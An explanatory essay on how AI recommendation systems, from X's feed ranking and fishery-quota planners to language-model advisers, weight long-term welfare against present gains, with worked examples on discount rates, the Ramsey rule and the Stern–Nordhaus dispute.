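# Weighting long-term welfare against present gains in AI-generated recommendations

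## What an AI recommendation trades off over time

AI systems now recommend many actions, from which video to watch next to how large next year's fishing quota should be, and the benefits and harms of those actions arrive at different times. Weighting long-term welfare against present gains means deciding how much an effect should count, given when it arrives. Welfare here is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, as distinct from clicks, spending or stated satisfaction. Economists call such decisions intertemporal choices and study mostly those made by households and governments. The same arithmetic applies to software that ranks options, because a ranking has to compare the early effects of one option with the late effects of another.

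Engineers can put the weighting in the objective function, the quantity they build or train a system to maximise. They can also fix a horizon, a date after which the system ignores all effects, or choose a training signal (the score from which a system learns) that favours some outcomes over others. If a system follows instructions in ordinary language, someone can state the weighting in a sentence.

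### A feed, a planner and an assistant

X, formerly Twitter, ranks the posts in its default "For You" feed with a formula short enough to print. For each candidate post a neural network predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, among them liking it, replying, reposting, lingering on it, following its author, blocking its author and reporting it. The score, in the documentation from X (2026), is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

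score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. All fifteen actions are responses to a post, and users mostly take them within moments of seeing it. The sum doesn't include later effects, such as whether the user slept badly or was glad a year later to have read the post.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 version of X's ranking algorithm. They distinguish forecasting reactions from setting how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes. In the 2023 code, a predicted reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 reduced the reply to 5. Kumari covered that release in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It lets outsiders see the parameters as well as the code.

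In an invented example, a patient explanation of pension rules has a 1% chance of drawing a reply and a 10% chance of a like, while a provocation has a 5% chance of each. With the 2023 weights, the explanation scores 0.185 and the provocation 0.70. With the reply at 5 and the like still at 0.5, the scores are 0.10 and 0.275, so the provocation leads either way. If the explanation would also save its reader a large sum in twenty years, neither score would change. X may well have considered whether people come back when it tuned its weights, but changing the weight of one quick reaction relative to another doesn't make the score include later welfare. It may not even change the feed much. In Li and Gao's simulation, the 2026 weights left the order of posts almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.995).

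Other companies build long-term outcomes into the training signal. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranking model at Netflix whose engineers worried that training on raw viewing histories would favour binge-watching over discovery. They therefore give more weight to the kinds of engagement that encourage members to return, explore more of the catalogue or stay engaged over time. Netflix uses these as proxies because they can be observed sooner than the true long-term outcomes, which are noisy and delayed. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reason for rewarding patterns of later user activity at Pinterest, and adds that a return visit is only partly attributable to any earlier recommendation. Online experiments showed gains in engagement and retention, and Pinterest now uses the method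 in its home feed, search and notifications.

Training a feed for retention rather than clicks gives more weight to the long term, but mainly to the company's long term rather than the user's. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) is open about the commercial motive, stating that the larger and stickier the user base, "the greater the potential for future monetization". Retention figures look the same whether someone keeps a subscription for ten years because it serves them well or just out of habit.

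The weight given to the future is easier to find in a planning program. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), a program observes the size of a simulated fish stock each year and sets a quota. It learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, aiming to maximize the discounted sum of catches over time. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes the same fishery and identifies the reward as the fish actually caught. The weight is set by the discount factor (γ), a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay, and somebody had to choose it. The trained program stops all fishing when the stock falls below a certain level, and it leaves somewhat more fish in the water than the known best policy does. In effect this is conservation, but the spared fish count in the program's objective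 only as future catch.

A horizon can matter as much as a discount factor. *Playing games against nature* (2012) computed the best harvest plan for a fishery over 33 years, the length of the available data. The plan alternates closures with harvests and earns about 35% more revenue than the historical pattern of fishing. In the last year it prescribes a large harvest, because nothing after year 33 counts and so there is "no reason not to exhaust the resource" while fishing still pays. The paper treats this as an artifact, with little effect on the revenue comparison. Fair enough for a comparison. For a fleet that followed the plan to the end, it would be the line that mattered most. (In practice a manager can recompute the plan every year with a fresh 33 years ahead, and then the final harvest never comes due.)

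An AI assistant that gives advice does not display a formula for weighing present against future gains, but its recommendation has to favour one or the other, even if the developer never specified a discount rate. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 language models a choice between receiving $20,000 from an investment in six months and a larger sum, in some versions $100,000, in ten years. Written instructions can supply a time horizon, but a model may not apply it. Some of the study's prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small open model at the centre of the study, still picked the ten-year option about half the time, depending on the order of the options. Only frontier models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the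 Claude family chose the option that met the deadline in at least 95% of cases.

### Three relations behind the word "long-term"

One trade-off is between a user now and the same user later. Somebody who watches videos until two in the morning and feels dreadful at work experiences both the gain and the loss, so they can compare them, regret the choice and change the settings. Quick reactions can also miss what a person cares about at the time. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared the feeds of 715 X users with the values they had stated in a survey. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts that matched them. This is a reason to doubt that a reaction measures even present welfare well, but it is not evidence about later regret, because the study concerns values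 at one moment.

A recommendation can also trade the welfare of future people against gains for living people. If a fleet empties a fishery this decade, part of the loss falls on people who do not exist yet. They cannot agree to the trade-off or ask for compensation. They also leave no engagement data, and nobody can survey them, whereas a feed company can survey its users a year later.

A tradeoff between people and ecosystems or animals need not involve time. When boats take the small fish that seabirds feed to their chicks, the chicks starve the same summer. People class such tradeoffs as "long-term" because much ecological damage is slow. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites earlier counts in which between 16% and 26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly mentioned other species, ecosystems or the environment. She adds that the guidelines that do mention them typically value them for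 what they do for people.

An AI planner's fishing quota can affect a skipper with a loan on the boat, the skipper's unborn grandchildren, and a colony of puffins. If the planner's discount rate is zero, a catch in fifty years counts as much as a catch today, so the skipper's old age and the grandchildren both gain weight. The puffins still count for nothing, because the reward is landed fish. They may do better if giving more weight to future catches leaves more fish in the sea, but that would be a side effect. Conversely, adding a term for puffins doesn't settle how much the grandchildren count. A single rate is crude even for people, because it gives the skipper's later years and a stranger's childhood the same weight when they fall in the same year, and many people would want to weight them differently.

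Newer planners can handle more complex objectives than total catch. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to a fish population with separate age groups. No choice of discount rate would settle how such a tool might reconcile performance with justice, for example where Indigenous communities rotate their harvests in ways that conventional evaluation ignores, and the paper leaves that question open.

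### Present value and the switching rate

Suppose plan A yields 100 now and plan B yields 300 in fifty years, in the same unit and with nothing else to choose between them. To compare them, an analyst converts B to its present value, which is what a later benefit counts as worth today, after discounting. With a yearly rate r and a delay of t years,

present value = benefit / (1 + r)^t

At 1% a year, the divisor is 1.01^50, or about 1.64, and B is worth 182. At 3%, the divisor is about 4.38, and B is worth 68. So B is worth more than A at 1% but less at 3%. The choice switches at about 2.2%, where (1 + r)^50 = 3 and the two plans tie.

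Only the discount rate has changed in this example. If someone raised a planning tool's default rate from 2% to 2.5%, B would fall from about 111 to 87 and the tool would reverse its advice. A user who saw only the advice could not tell whether the default or the facts had changed.

The switching rate depends heavily on the delay. If plan B paid its 300 after ten years, A would win only at rates above 11.6%. If it paid after two hundred years, A would win at any rate above about 0.55%. Over a month, a rate of 3% a year reduces a benefit's value by only about 0.25%. A percentage point's difference in the rate therefore matters a great deal for forests and fisheries but very little for an app user's next few weeks. A feed that neglects those weeks is more likely to have left them out of its score than to have discounted them too heavily.

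A rate is also only one way to produce weights. The weight is the number that multiplies an effect at a particular date. A rate generates a whole schedule of weights that shrink smoothly and never quite reach zero, while a horizon cuts the schedule off. Rios-Sialer and colleagues write the general case as a reward multiplied by a weight that depends on its delay, and leave the shape of that dependence open. Applied to the two plans:

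| Rule | Weight on year 10 | Weight on year 50 | Plan B counts as | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, no horizon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 | B |
| 1%, no horizon | 0.91 | 0.61 | 182 | B |
| 2.2%, no horizon | 0.80 | 0.33 | 100 | tie |
| 3%, no horizon | 0.74 | 0.23 | 68 | A |
| 0%, 33-year horizon | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | A |

"Zero discount rate" is an accurate but misleading description of the tool in the last row, because the tool gives no weight to anything after its 33-year horizon. Year 30 gets full weight, compared with about 0.41 under a 3% rate, but year 34 gets none. Making plan B ten times larger would therefore not change the tool's recommendation, though it would make B win easily under the 3% rule.

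A system's recommendations can imply a weight on the future even if it never states one. If it accepts the figures for both plans and recommends A, it has acted as though its discount rate were above 2.2%. The rate that would explain a system's choices is called its implied discount rate. In the investment question, $20,000 in six months and $100,000 in ten years are worth the same today at a rate of about 18.5% a year, so a model that takes the early money when no deadline applies appears to have a higher rate. No ordinary rate fits X's published score, because it gives later effects on the reader's welfare zero weight, however large they are.

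Such inferences need some care. A model might take the early money because it doubts that the later sum will arrive, or because that option was listed first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that the time preferences of language models shift with context, so a single system can have several implied discount rates, depending on how the question is put. An assistant could try to avoid the problem by laying out both plans and letting the user choose. This is often the right thing to do, and it leaves the final weighting to the user, but the assistant still decides which plans to present and how far ahead to describe their effects.

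The same 1% discount rate can have different justifications. One is pure time preference (δ), which means B's 300 counts for less only because it comes later, even if it is certain to arrive and the people who get it are no richer than people today. Another is uncertainty, since the benefit may never arrive. If the plan has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years and delivering the 300. The expected benefit is then about 182, almost the same as the 1% rate gave. A third is growing wealth, since people in fifty years may be richer, and extra money does less for someone who already has plenty.

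Mixing up these grounds for discounting leads to errors. An analyst who multiplies B by its 60% chance of success, and then applies a rate that already includes an allowance for failure, has counted the same risk twice. The wealth argument applies to money and goods, but not when the 300 are already units of welfare, and it reverses if people fifty years from now will be poorer. The social discount rate (ρ) is the yearly rate at which a public decision reduces later costs and benefits measured in consumption or money. It usually combines pure time preference with growing wealth through the Ramsey rule. Pure time preference is the only ground for discounting that gives less weight to welfare itself because of when it occurs.

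## Whether a benefit counts for less because it comes later

Economists and philosophers have argued for a century over whether to discount welfare itself, and at what rate. Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, traces much of the disagreement between the climate economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern to their views on discounting. Nordhaus set the rate of pure time preference (𝛿) at 1.5% a year, while Stern set it at 0.1%, and only to allow for the risk of human extinction.

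The choice of discount rate can change what an AI adviser recommends, as a hypothetical case shows. A town's water authority asks the adviser whether to seal an old chemical dump. Sealing it would lower the welfare of present residents by 100 units and prevent a loss of 300 units for residents two hundred years from now. The authority trusts both figures, and the later residents will be no richer or poorer than the present ones. At a discount rate of zero, the 300 units count in full, and the adviser recommends sealing the dump. At 1.5% a year, they count as only about 15, and the adviser recommends leaving it unsealed.

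### The case for zero

The argument for a zero rate has two premises. The first is that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. The second is that when someone lives is no more relevant to how much their welfare counts than where they live. It follows that welfare doesn't count for less merely because it comes later.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that the time at which someone exists "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view". *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) quotes the passage, including the one exception he allowed, that effects on posterity are less certain. In his 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

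The premise about equal welfare rests on what philosophers call universalizability. Arrow (1995) explains in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* that, under this principle, a moral judgment may treat people differently because of a relevant property, but never just because they are one person rather than another. Cost-benefit analysts already treat everyone as equal in this sense when they assess short-lived policies. Arrow thought the principle reasonable, though he ended up rejecting a zero rate.

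Derek Parfit defended the comparison between time and place, first alone and later with Tyler Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). He pointed out that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts at some per cent per yard. People far away may be harder to help, and we may know less about what they need, but then we should count the difficulty and the ignorance themselves. The same goes for time. An analyst who uses a yearly discount rate to account for uncertainty will undervalue late effects that are certain. Parfit's examples in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* include accidental deaths from escaped radiation, which are no less bad for the victims if they happen in a later century.

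Chichilnisky and colleagues calculate that, at a discount rate of 2% a year, a life that starts in 35 years is worth half as much as an identical life that starts now. They describe this as discrimination by date of birth. Some public policy already avoids it. Arrow observes that rules on nuclear waste call for keeping the chance of a rupture very small over ten thousand years, which makes sense only if regulators hardly discount at all.

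A critic of the conclusion can either deny a premise or accept both for the sake of argument and show that they have intolerable implications. Economists have mostly done the latter.

### How much saving a zero rate implies

Suppose a planner manages wealth that earns a constant return r, on behalf of a population that never dies out. Welfare at each moment is the logarithm of consumption, so a 1% rise in consumption adds the same welfare whether people are rich or poor. The planner maximises total welfare, discounted at a rate δ.

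On the best plan, consumption grows at r − δ a year, because waiting earns r while the planner marks later welfare down by δ. If we convert this growing consumption into today's money at the return r, the growth and the conversion nearly cancel, and each later year's consumption shrinks at exactly δ. The whole stream is then worth c/δ today, where c is present consumption. Since the planner can spend no more than the wealth W,

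c = δ × W

Wealth of 1,000 therefore allows initial consumption of 15 a year if δ is 1.5%, 1 a year if δ is 0.1%, and nothing if δ is zero. Strictly, there is no best plan when δ is zero, because consuming a smaller share of wealth is always better in the long run, but consuming nothing is the worst plan of all.

Arrow gets a less extreme figure by assuming that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. He measures this by θ, which is 1 for the logarithm and higher when the value falls faster. If δ is zero and θ is above 1, the planner saves 1/θ of income, whatever the return. The estimates Arrow cites put θ at 1.5 or less, so the planner saves at least two-thirds. Arrow considered that an unacceptable strain on the present generation and concluded that δ must be positive, "very tentatively" about 1%. He credits the underlying argument to the economist Tjalling Koopmans.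 Ramsey had also admitted that his own rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

Does a positive δ solve it? In the same model the saved share of income is (1 − δ/r)/θ. With a return of 5% a year, that gives:

| δ | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (no best plan) | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 65% | 33% |
| 1% | 80% | 53% | 27% |
| 1.5% | 70% | 47% | 23% |

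Using Arrow's 1% rate instead of zero lowers saving from 67% to 53%, which will probably still seem too high to anyone who finds 67% monstrous. Raising θ from 1.5 to 3 lowers saving much more, but θ is a judgment about inequality between richer and poorer generations, which belongs with the social discount rate. The model also assumes that wealth earns 5% forever, however much accumulates. So most of the alarming result comes from assumptions other than the zero rate.

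Chichilnisky and colleagues report a theorem by Asheim and Buchholz that makes the same point in general form. Under a certain assumption about technology, for any efficient plan in which consumption never falls, there is some way of measuring welfare without discounting that ranks that plan best. A zero discount rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much people must save. Chichilnisky and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail in a climate emergency.

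Parfit gave a different and better reply. If we believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors, we can state that limit directly. The belief is about how much duty requires, and it gives us no reason to think that later welfare matters less. A discount rate is a poor way to express it, because it excuses people from trivial sacrifices as well as crushing ones. If the town's 100 units are a small fraction of what its residents enjoy, sealing the dump is not an excessive sacrifice, yet at a rate of 1.5% the adviser would still tell the authority to leave it unsealed.

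An adviser built on Parfit's reply would set δ at zero and add a floor for the consumption of people now alive, which no recommendation could breach, whatever the gain. The adviser would tell the water authority to seal the dump, but it would not tell a finance ministry to save two-thirds of the national income. Somebody still has to choose the floor, and neither premise of the argument for zero determines its level.

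This dispute may matter less in practice than its intensity suggests. Chichilnisky and colleagues quote a 2007 comment in which Arrow, who still believed δ should be positive, judged the case for limiting carbon dioxide strong enough to hold whether or not it is.

### Futures without an end

Koopmans also had a purely logical worry about treating all generations alike. Arrow illustrates it with an investment that only the first generation can make, where each unit given up yields a small benefit every year forever. Without discounting, the benefits add up to infinity, so any sacrifice is worth making and a larger one is always better.

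Peter Diamond published the sharpest form of the problem in 1965. Write each possible future as an endless list of welfare levels, one for each generation, every level lying between 0 and 1. We want a ranking of all such lists that is complete, so that it compares any two of them, and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The ranking should also meet three conditions:

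- Sensitivity: if no generation is worse off in x than in y, and at least one is better off, then x ranks above y.
- Equal treatment: if x and y differ only because two generations have swapped their levels, then x and y rank equally.
- Continuity: if every list in a sequence is at least as good as y, and the sequence converges to x, then x is at least as good as y, and likewise for "at most as good". The distance between two lists is the largest gap in any single generation (or, more exactly, the smallest number that no gap exceeds).

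Diamond's theorem is that no complete, continuous ranking of all infinite lists of welfare levels can both treat every time equally and prefer one list to another whenever it is better at some time and worse at none. We could respond by dropping equal treatment, continuity or completeness, or by ranking only some of the lists. Because dropping equal treatment is only one of these options, the theorem doesn't prove that we must discount, though people often take it that way.

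Growth economists of the 1960s gave up completeness by adopting an overtaking criterion, which compares running totals of welfare. In one simple version, a list of welfare levels x is at least as good as another list y if, from some generation onwards, the total so far in x never falls below the total so far in y. The criterion treats generations equally, because swapping two generations' welfare levels doesn't change the totals once both generations have passed. But it can't rank every pair of lists. Suppose the first generation gains 1 from choosing x over y, the second loses 2, the third gains 2, the fourth loses 2, and so on for ever. The difference in totals alternates between 1 and −1, so neither list stays ahead.

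The criterion also sets no limit on how much one generation should sacrifice for later ones. If the first generation gives up 3 units and every later one gains 0.1, the totals are equal after thirty later generations, and the investment is ahead from then on. If the first generation gives up 3,000 units instead, the investment still comes out ahead, but only after 30,000 later generations.

In most cases, an adviser doesn't need to worry much about this. It compares a handful of plans, and if two plans for the dump have the same effects after a thousand years, the difference between them is a finite sum. Chichilnisky and colleagues add some history that weakens the case for applying the theorem to public policy. Koopmans had set out to study the impatience of an individual consumer, and Diamond later told Stern that results of this kind should not decide whether we discount the welfare of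 future generations. According to Arrow, Koopmans himself preferred neutrality between generations on ethical grounds.

### The chance that nobody survives

Sidgwick's exception for uncertainty leads to a kind of discounting compatible with both premises. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.999^100, or about 90%, and its chance of lasting two centuries is about 82%. The later residents' 300 units then have an expected value of about 246, and the adviser still recommends sealing the dump.

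Economists often include the risk that later residents won't exist as part of δ in their formulas, but this risk isn't pure time preference, because those residents' welfare counts in full if they do exist.

Chichilnisky and colleagues derive the same weighting from a thought experiment about fairness, in which someone has to choose a policy without knowing which person they will turn out to be. With a fixed population, a fair lottery gives them an equal chance of being anybody. With endless generations no such lottery is possible, because infinitely many equal chances can't add up to one. The lottery instead gives everyone an equal chance on the condition that their generation exists. This works if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. At a constant population and a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect roughly another thousand years, so the number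 is finite. If the population grew by 0.2% a year forever, it would grow faster than the chance of survival fell, and the expected number would be infinite.

Where the condition holds and there are limits to how good or bad a life can be, Diamond's difficulty goes away. Chichilnisky and colleagues prove that a complete, transitive, continuous and sensitive ranking then exists and satisfies a suitable version of equal treatment. They have to rank only the lists with a finite expected population. No real planner faces a population that is certain to last forever, so I think this restriction is reasonable, though it looks too convenient at first.

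They do assume that nobody can affect the background risk, which they attribute to such things as asteroids and the ageing of the sun. For plans that change the risk, a fixed discount rate gives badly wrong answers. Suppose a policy cuts the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05%. The chance of surviving a century rises from about 90% to 95%, and the expected future doubles to about two thousand years. An adviser with a fixed discount rate of 0.1% would miss the whole benefit. It should estimate the chance of survival separately for each plan.

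A benefit can fail to arrive for reasons other than extinction. The town might be empty in two hundred years, or a new treatment might have made the chemicals harmless. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a discount for outcomes that the analyst's model leaves out. This supports a positive rate but not pure time preference, and the paper's rates tend to be lower than those economists infer from people's behaviour. Discounting for risk does not remove the problem of sacrifice, since at a rate of 0.1% the planner with wealth of 1,000 still consumes only 1.

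### Duties to people close to us

A more direct objection is to the premise that equal welfare counts equally, whoever has it, which most of us don't live by. Simon Caney, a political philosopher, argues that a person's place in time is the wrong kind of feature to reduce their moral status. Mogensen replies that caring less about someone need not mean giving them a lower status. He cares more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower status, or that everyone else ought to favour her too. Philosophers call reasons like his agent-relative, because they depend on how the person acting is related to the person affected. Our ties to future generations weaken with each one, from our children to our grandchildren and beyond. Mogensen uses the term "discounting for kinship" for weighting each generation's welfare by the strength of those ties. Joseph Heath,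 another philosopher, has also defended a positive discount rate as permissible.

Parfit had already seen that kinship can't justify a constant discount rate. We owe everyone some concern, and kinship adds extra concern that fades as our descendants become more distant. Our remote descendants may get none of this extra concern, but we have no reason to count them for less than strangers alive today.

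In an invented example, a stranger's welfare has a weight of 1 and our own has a weight of 10, and the bonus of 9 halves with each generation of thirty years. The next three generations then get weights of 5.5, 3.25 and about 2.1. The implied discount rate is about 2% a year over the first generation, 1.4% over the third, and 0.015% between the tenth and the eleventh. The weight never falls below a tenth of our own. At a constant rate of 1.5%, it would fall below a tenth after about 155 years and keep falling. Mogensen calculates that after five hundred years at that constant rate, the welfare of one of us would be worth that of 1,710 descendants. Anyone who accepts the rate on grounds of kinship must therefore also value one of us above 1,710 living strangers. He considers that excessive clan loyalty and suggests that the weight should never drop below about 1/500.

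Under the ten-to-one schedule, the adviser values the later residents' 300 units at about 33 and recommends leaving the dump alone, so partiality can change the advice. But if sealing the dump would spare them 1,100 units, the adviser would recommend it whether they lived two hundred or two thousand years from now, because even at a tenth of its value the benefit comes to 110. Under any constant positive discount rate, the adviser would stop recommending it if the residents lived far enough in the future.

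It also matters whose kin the later residents are. Many may descend from people who now live elsewhere and would be strangers to most of today's townspeople. Mogensen gives the example of a citizen of a rich country who chooses between paying for climate policy, which will help people in poor countries later, and paying for clean water there now. That citizen may have no family ties to either group, in which case kinship gives no reason to discount the later benefit.

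Mogensen answers this by considering what all living people owe together. Suppose two mothers who are strangers can jointly rescue two of three drowning people, who are each mother's child and someone unrelated to both. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the third person, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, he suggests, humanity as a whole has more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones, because the next generation consists of its children. The example is persuasive about the mothers, but Mogensen leaves open whether "the world community now" is the sort of group that can have reasons. Even if it is, he concludes, the weight can't fall any faster, since we could ask how humanity should treat living strangers discovered on another planet.

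An adviser would therefore need to know on whose behalf it is advising. A family trust may favour the family's own grandchildren, but a regional water authority has a much weaker claim to such partiality. Mogensen also argues that favouring ourselves over our descendants is permitted but never required, and that favouring nearer descendants over distant ones is required only to a modest degree. An adviser would do better to ask its users before applying the full discount, because they might not want to use that permission.

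Arrow proposes a simpler partiality. Each generation gives extra weight to itself and treats all later generations alike, or at least all the distant ones. He cites a survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney in which people valued benefits a century away only slightly more than benefits two centuries away. No constant positive discount rate fits that pattern. In the town, if present residents counted double, the 300 units would be worth 150, and the adviser would recommend sealing the dump. Its recommendation would change only if present residents counted more than three times as much.

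Arrow then tries to recover a discount rate. Each generation knows that its heirs will favour themselves in turn, so what it leaves them depends on how much it expects them to consume. He argues that the resulting path of saving looks much as it would if everybody discounted at a constant rate, and takes this as a foundation for positive pure time preference. I doubt that it justifies one, at least in advice. The argument predicts what generations will do when none of them can bind the next, but it is no reason to think that the welfare of the tenth generation matters less than that of the fifth. An adviser should use the prediction to forecast how much of a bequest will survive, but not to change the weight it gives each generation's welfare.

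### A person's own later years

Feeds and assistants mostly trade off one person's present against the same person's future, and the case for allowing a discount is stronger here than between generations. Cowen's blog post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) argues from preferences. If welfare consists in getting what one prefers, then someone who prefers to have good things early is better off getting them early. That preference may be irrational, but so is caring about the Knicks, the New York basketball team, and we still count that. The argument doesn't apply between generations, because the people who would like the benefit early are not the people who would lose it.

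The argument is weaker than it looks, even when applied to a single person's life. A woman of thirty may prefer to spend her savings now, but she will also have preferences at sixty, and anyone who counts preferences has to explain why only the earlier ones should decide.

Other philosophers ground the discount in personal identity. In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) considers the idea that it is rational to care less about one's distant future because less of oneself will be there to enjoy it. At sixty the woman will share fewer memories and aims with herself at thirty (direct links called connectedness), though a chain of overlapping links will still join the two (continuity). Ahmed argues that the standard version of the idea, which treats both as reasons for concern, justifies only an irrational kind of discounting that others can exploit.

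Such exploitation could work as follows. Suppose half of her concern for her future self stays fixed and the other half fades by 10% a year. If she is offered 100 units of welfare in ten years or 104 in eleven, she values them today at 67.4 and 68.3, so she will pay a little for the later one. Ten years on, the choice is between 100 now and 104 in a year, which she values at 98.8, so she will pay again to switch back. She has then paid twice for the 100 she could have had for free. Present bias in the users of feeds has the same structure. The kinship schedule also combines a fixed part with a fading one, so a society that used it would revise its plans too. Mogensen thinks this is not a failing in a society, because different people with different ties make its later decisions, but one person has much less of an excuse.

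Suppose she has thought it over and still wants to discount her later welfare at a steady 3% a year. An adviser could warn her what she will lose at sixty and then respect the choice, because the gain and the loss are both hers. But Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that some people's impatience about their own affairs can't justify discriminating between different people by when they are born. If she sat on the water authority's board and the adviser applied her 3% rate to the dump, the later residents' 300 units would count for less than one unit today.

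The argument from identity may even be a reason not to discount later benefits. If the woman at sixty is partly a different person, then spending her pension at thirty is closer to taking from someone else, and an adviser would have more reason to object.

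## How the social discount rate is built and what it does to a recommendation

The adviser in the dump example compared units of welfare, but a real water authority has only prices, such as the cost of sealing the dump now and the cost of cleaning up poisoned wells later. To compare these costs, it needs a social discount rate (ρ).

Economists usually calculate it with the Ramsey rule, which goes back to Ramsey's 1928 paper. In words, later money counts for less each year at the rate at which we discount welfare itself (δ), plus the rate at which growing wealth makes extra money less useful. In symbols,

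ρ = δ + ηg

where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and η is how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer (the quantity Arrow called θ).

To derive the rule, suppose an extra pound is worth 1/c^η to someone who consumes c. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from it, and if η is 2, a quarter. After t years of growth, consumption has risen by a factor of (1 + g)^t, so an extra pound does only 1/(1 + g)^(ηt) as much good as it does today. Pure time preference then divides that good by (1 + δ)^t. The combined weight has to equal 1/(1 + ρ)^t, which gives

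1 + ρ = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

For small rates the right-hand side is very close to 1 + δ + ηg.

The discount rate can therefore differ from zero even when δ is zero. With consumption growing at 2% a year and η at 1, an authority that counts all welfare equally should still discount money at 2%. If it expects consumption to shrink by 1% a year, its rate becomes −1%, and a later pound counts for more than a present one.

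### Stern against Nordhaus

Stern's review of the economics of climate change for the British government (2006) and Nordhaus's work of the same period used the same rule with different inputs. Stern had δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives 1.4% a year. Nordhaus had 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5.5%. (These are rates at typical growth. In both men's models the rate moves as growth does.) Damage of $1 million in a hundred years then counts today as about $249,000 or about $4,700. Swapping the inputs one at a time shows where the gap comes from:

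| Inputs (δ + η × g) | ρ | $1 million in 100 years counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Stern: 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's g: 0.1 + 1 × 2 | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η: 0.1 + 2 × 1.3 | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ: 1.5 + 1 × 1.3 | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ: 0.1 + 2 × 2 | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus: 1.5 + 2 × 2 | 5.5% | $4,700 |

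Suppose an AI adviser is deciding whether to recommend spending $50,000 now to prevent that damage. It would recommend the spending with Stern's inputs but not with Nordhaus's. Pure time preference, δ, gets most of the attention in this dispute, but replacing either man's δ with the other's wouldn't change the advice. δ accounts for 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and η and g account for the rest. If the adviser's owners settle only the ethics of pure time preference, they resolve perhaps a third of the disagreement.

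The growth term also depends on an assumption about who suffers the damage, because the rule treats the people who pay now and the people who benefit later as one average person who gets steadily richer. In an invented case, the payer consumes $40,000 a year and the damage falls on a poor country where people now consume $4,000. At 2% growth, their descendants will consume about $29,000 in a hundred years, which is still less than the payer consumes today. With η at 2, an extra dollar is worth about 1.9 times as much to them as to the payer. With that weight and a century of discounting at Nordhaus's 1.5% for δ, the million dollars of damage would count as about $430,000 instead of $4,700. A high η usually supports doing less about climate change because people in the future are expected to be richer, but in this case it supports doing more because the people harmed are still poorer than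 the payer.

### Choosing the inputs by judgement or from markets

Stern chose δ and η largely on ethical grounds, which economists call the prescriptive approach. Governments that use this approach call the result a social time preference rate. Nordhaus took the descriptive approach, choosing inputs that reproduce actual investment returns. Governments call a rate based on those returns a social opportunity cost rate, because the money for a public project could have earned that return elsewhere.

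The descriptive side objects that an ethical rate can waste money. Invested at 5.5% a year, the $50,000 would grow to about $10.6 million in a century, enough to pay for the damage ten times over. On this view, leaving the victims a fund could be better than preventing the damage.

The fund works only if someone sets it up and every government leaves it alone for a hundred years. The 5.5% return is also risky. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the British Treasury, reports that in June 2026 inflation-protected government bonds with maturities from ten to forty years paid between 1.7% and 2.2% a year above inflation. At 2%, the fund would reach about $362,000 after a century, and the victims would be better off if someone had prevented the damage. The objection works against an ethical rate only when the comparison is with a return of similar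 risk that will reach the people who bear the loss.

Market rates have a different weakness, because they reflect choices that savers and lenders make with their own lives in mind, and people who aren't born yet can't trade. They also move for reasons unrelated to what we owe future generations. For some years British bond yields differed greatly from the official discount rate, which Freeman and Groom attribute partly to quantitative easing, the central bank's large-scale bond buying. A planning tool that took its rate from the bond market would have changed its advice on forests and flood walls because of monetary policy.

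A single market return, even perfectly measured, does not determine δ and η. With growth at 2%, a rate of 5.5% fits Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and η of 2, but it also fits a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7. At 1% growth, the two pairs give rates of 3.5% and 2.8%, and at zero growth they give 1.5% and 0.1%. An adviser that compares scenarios with different growth rates therefore needs separate values for δ and η.

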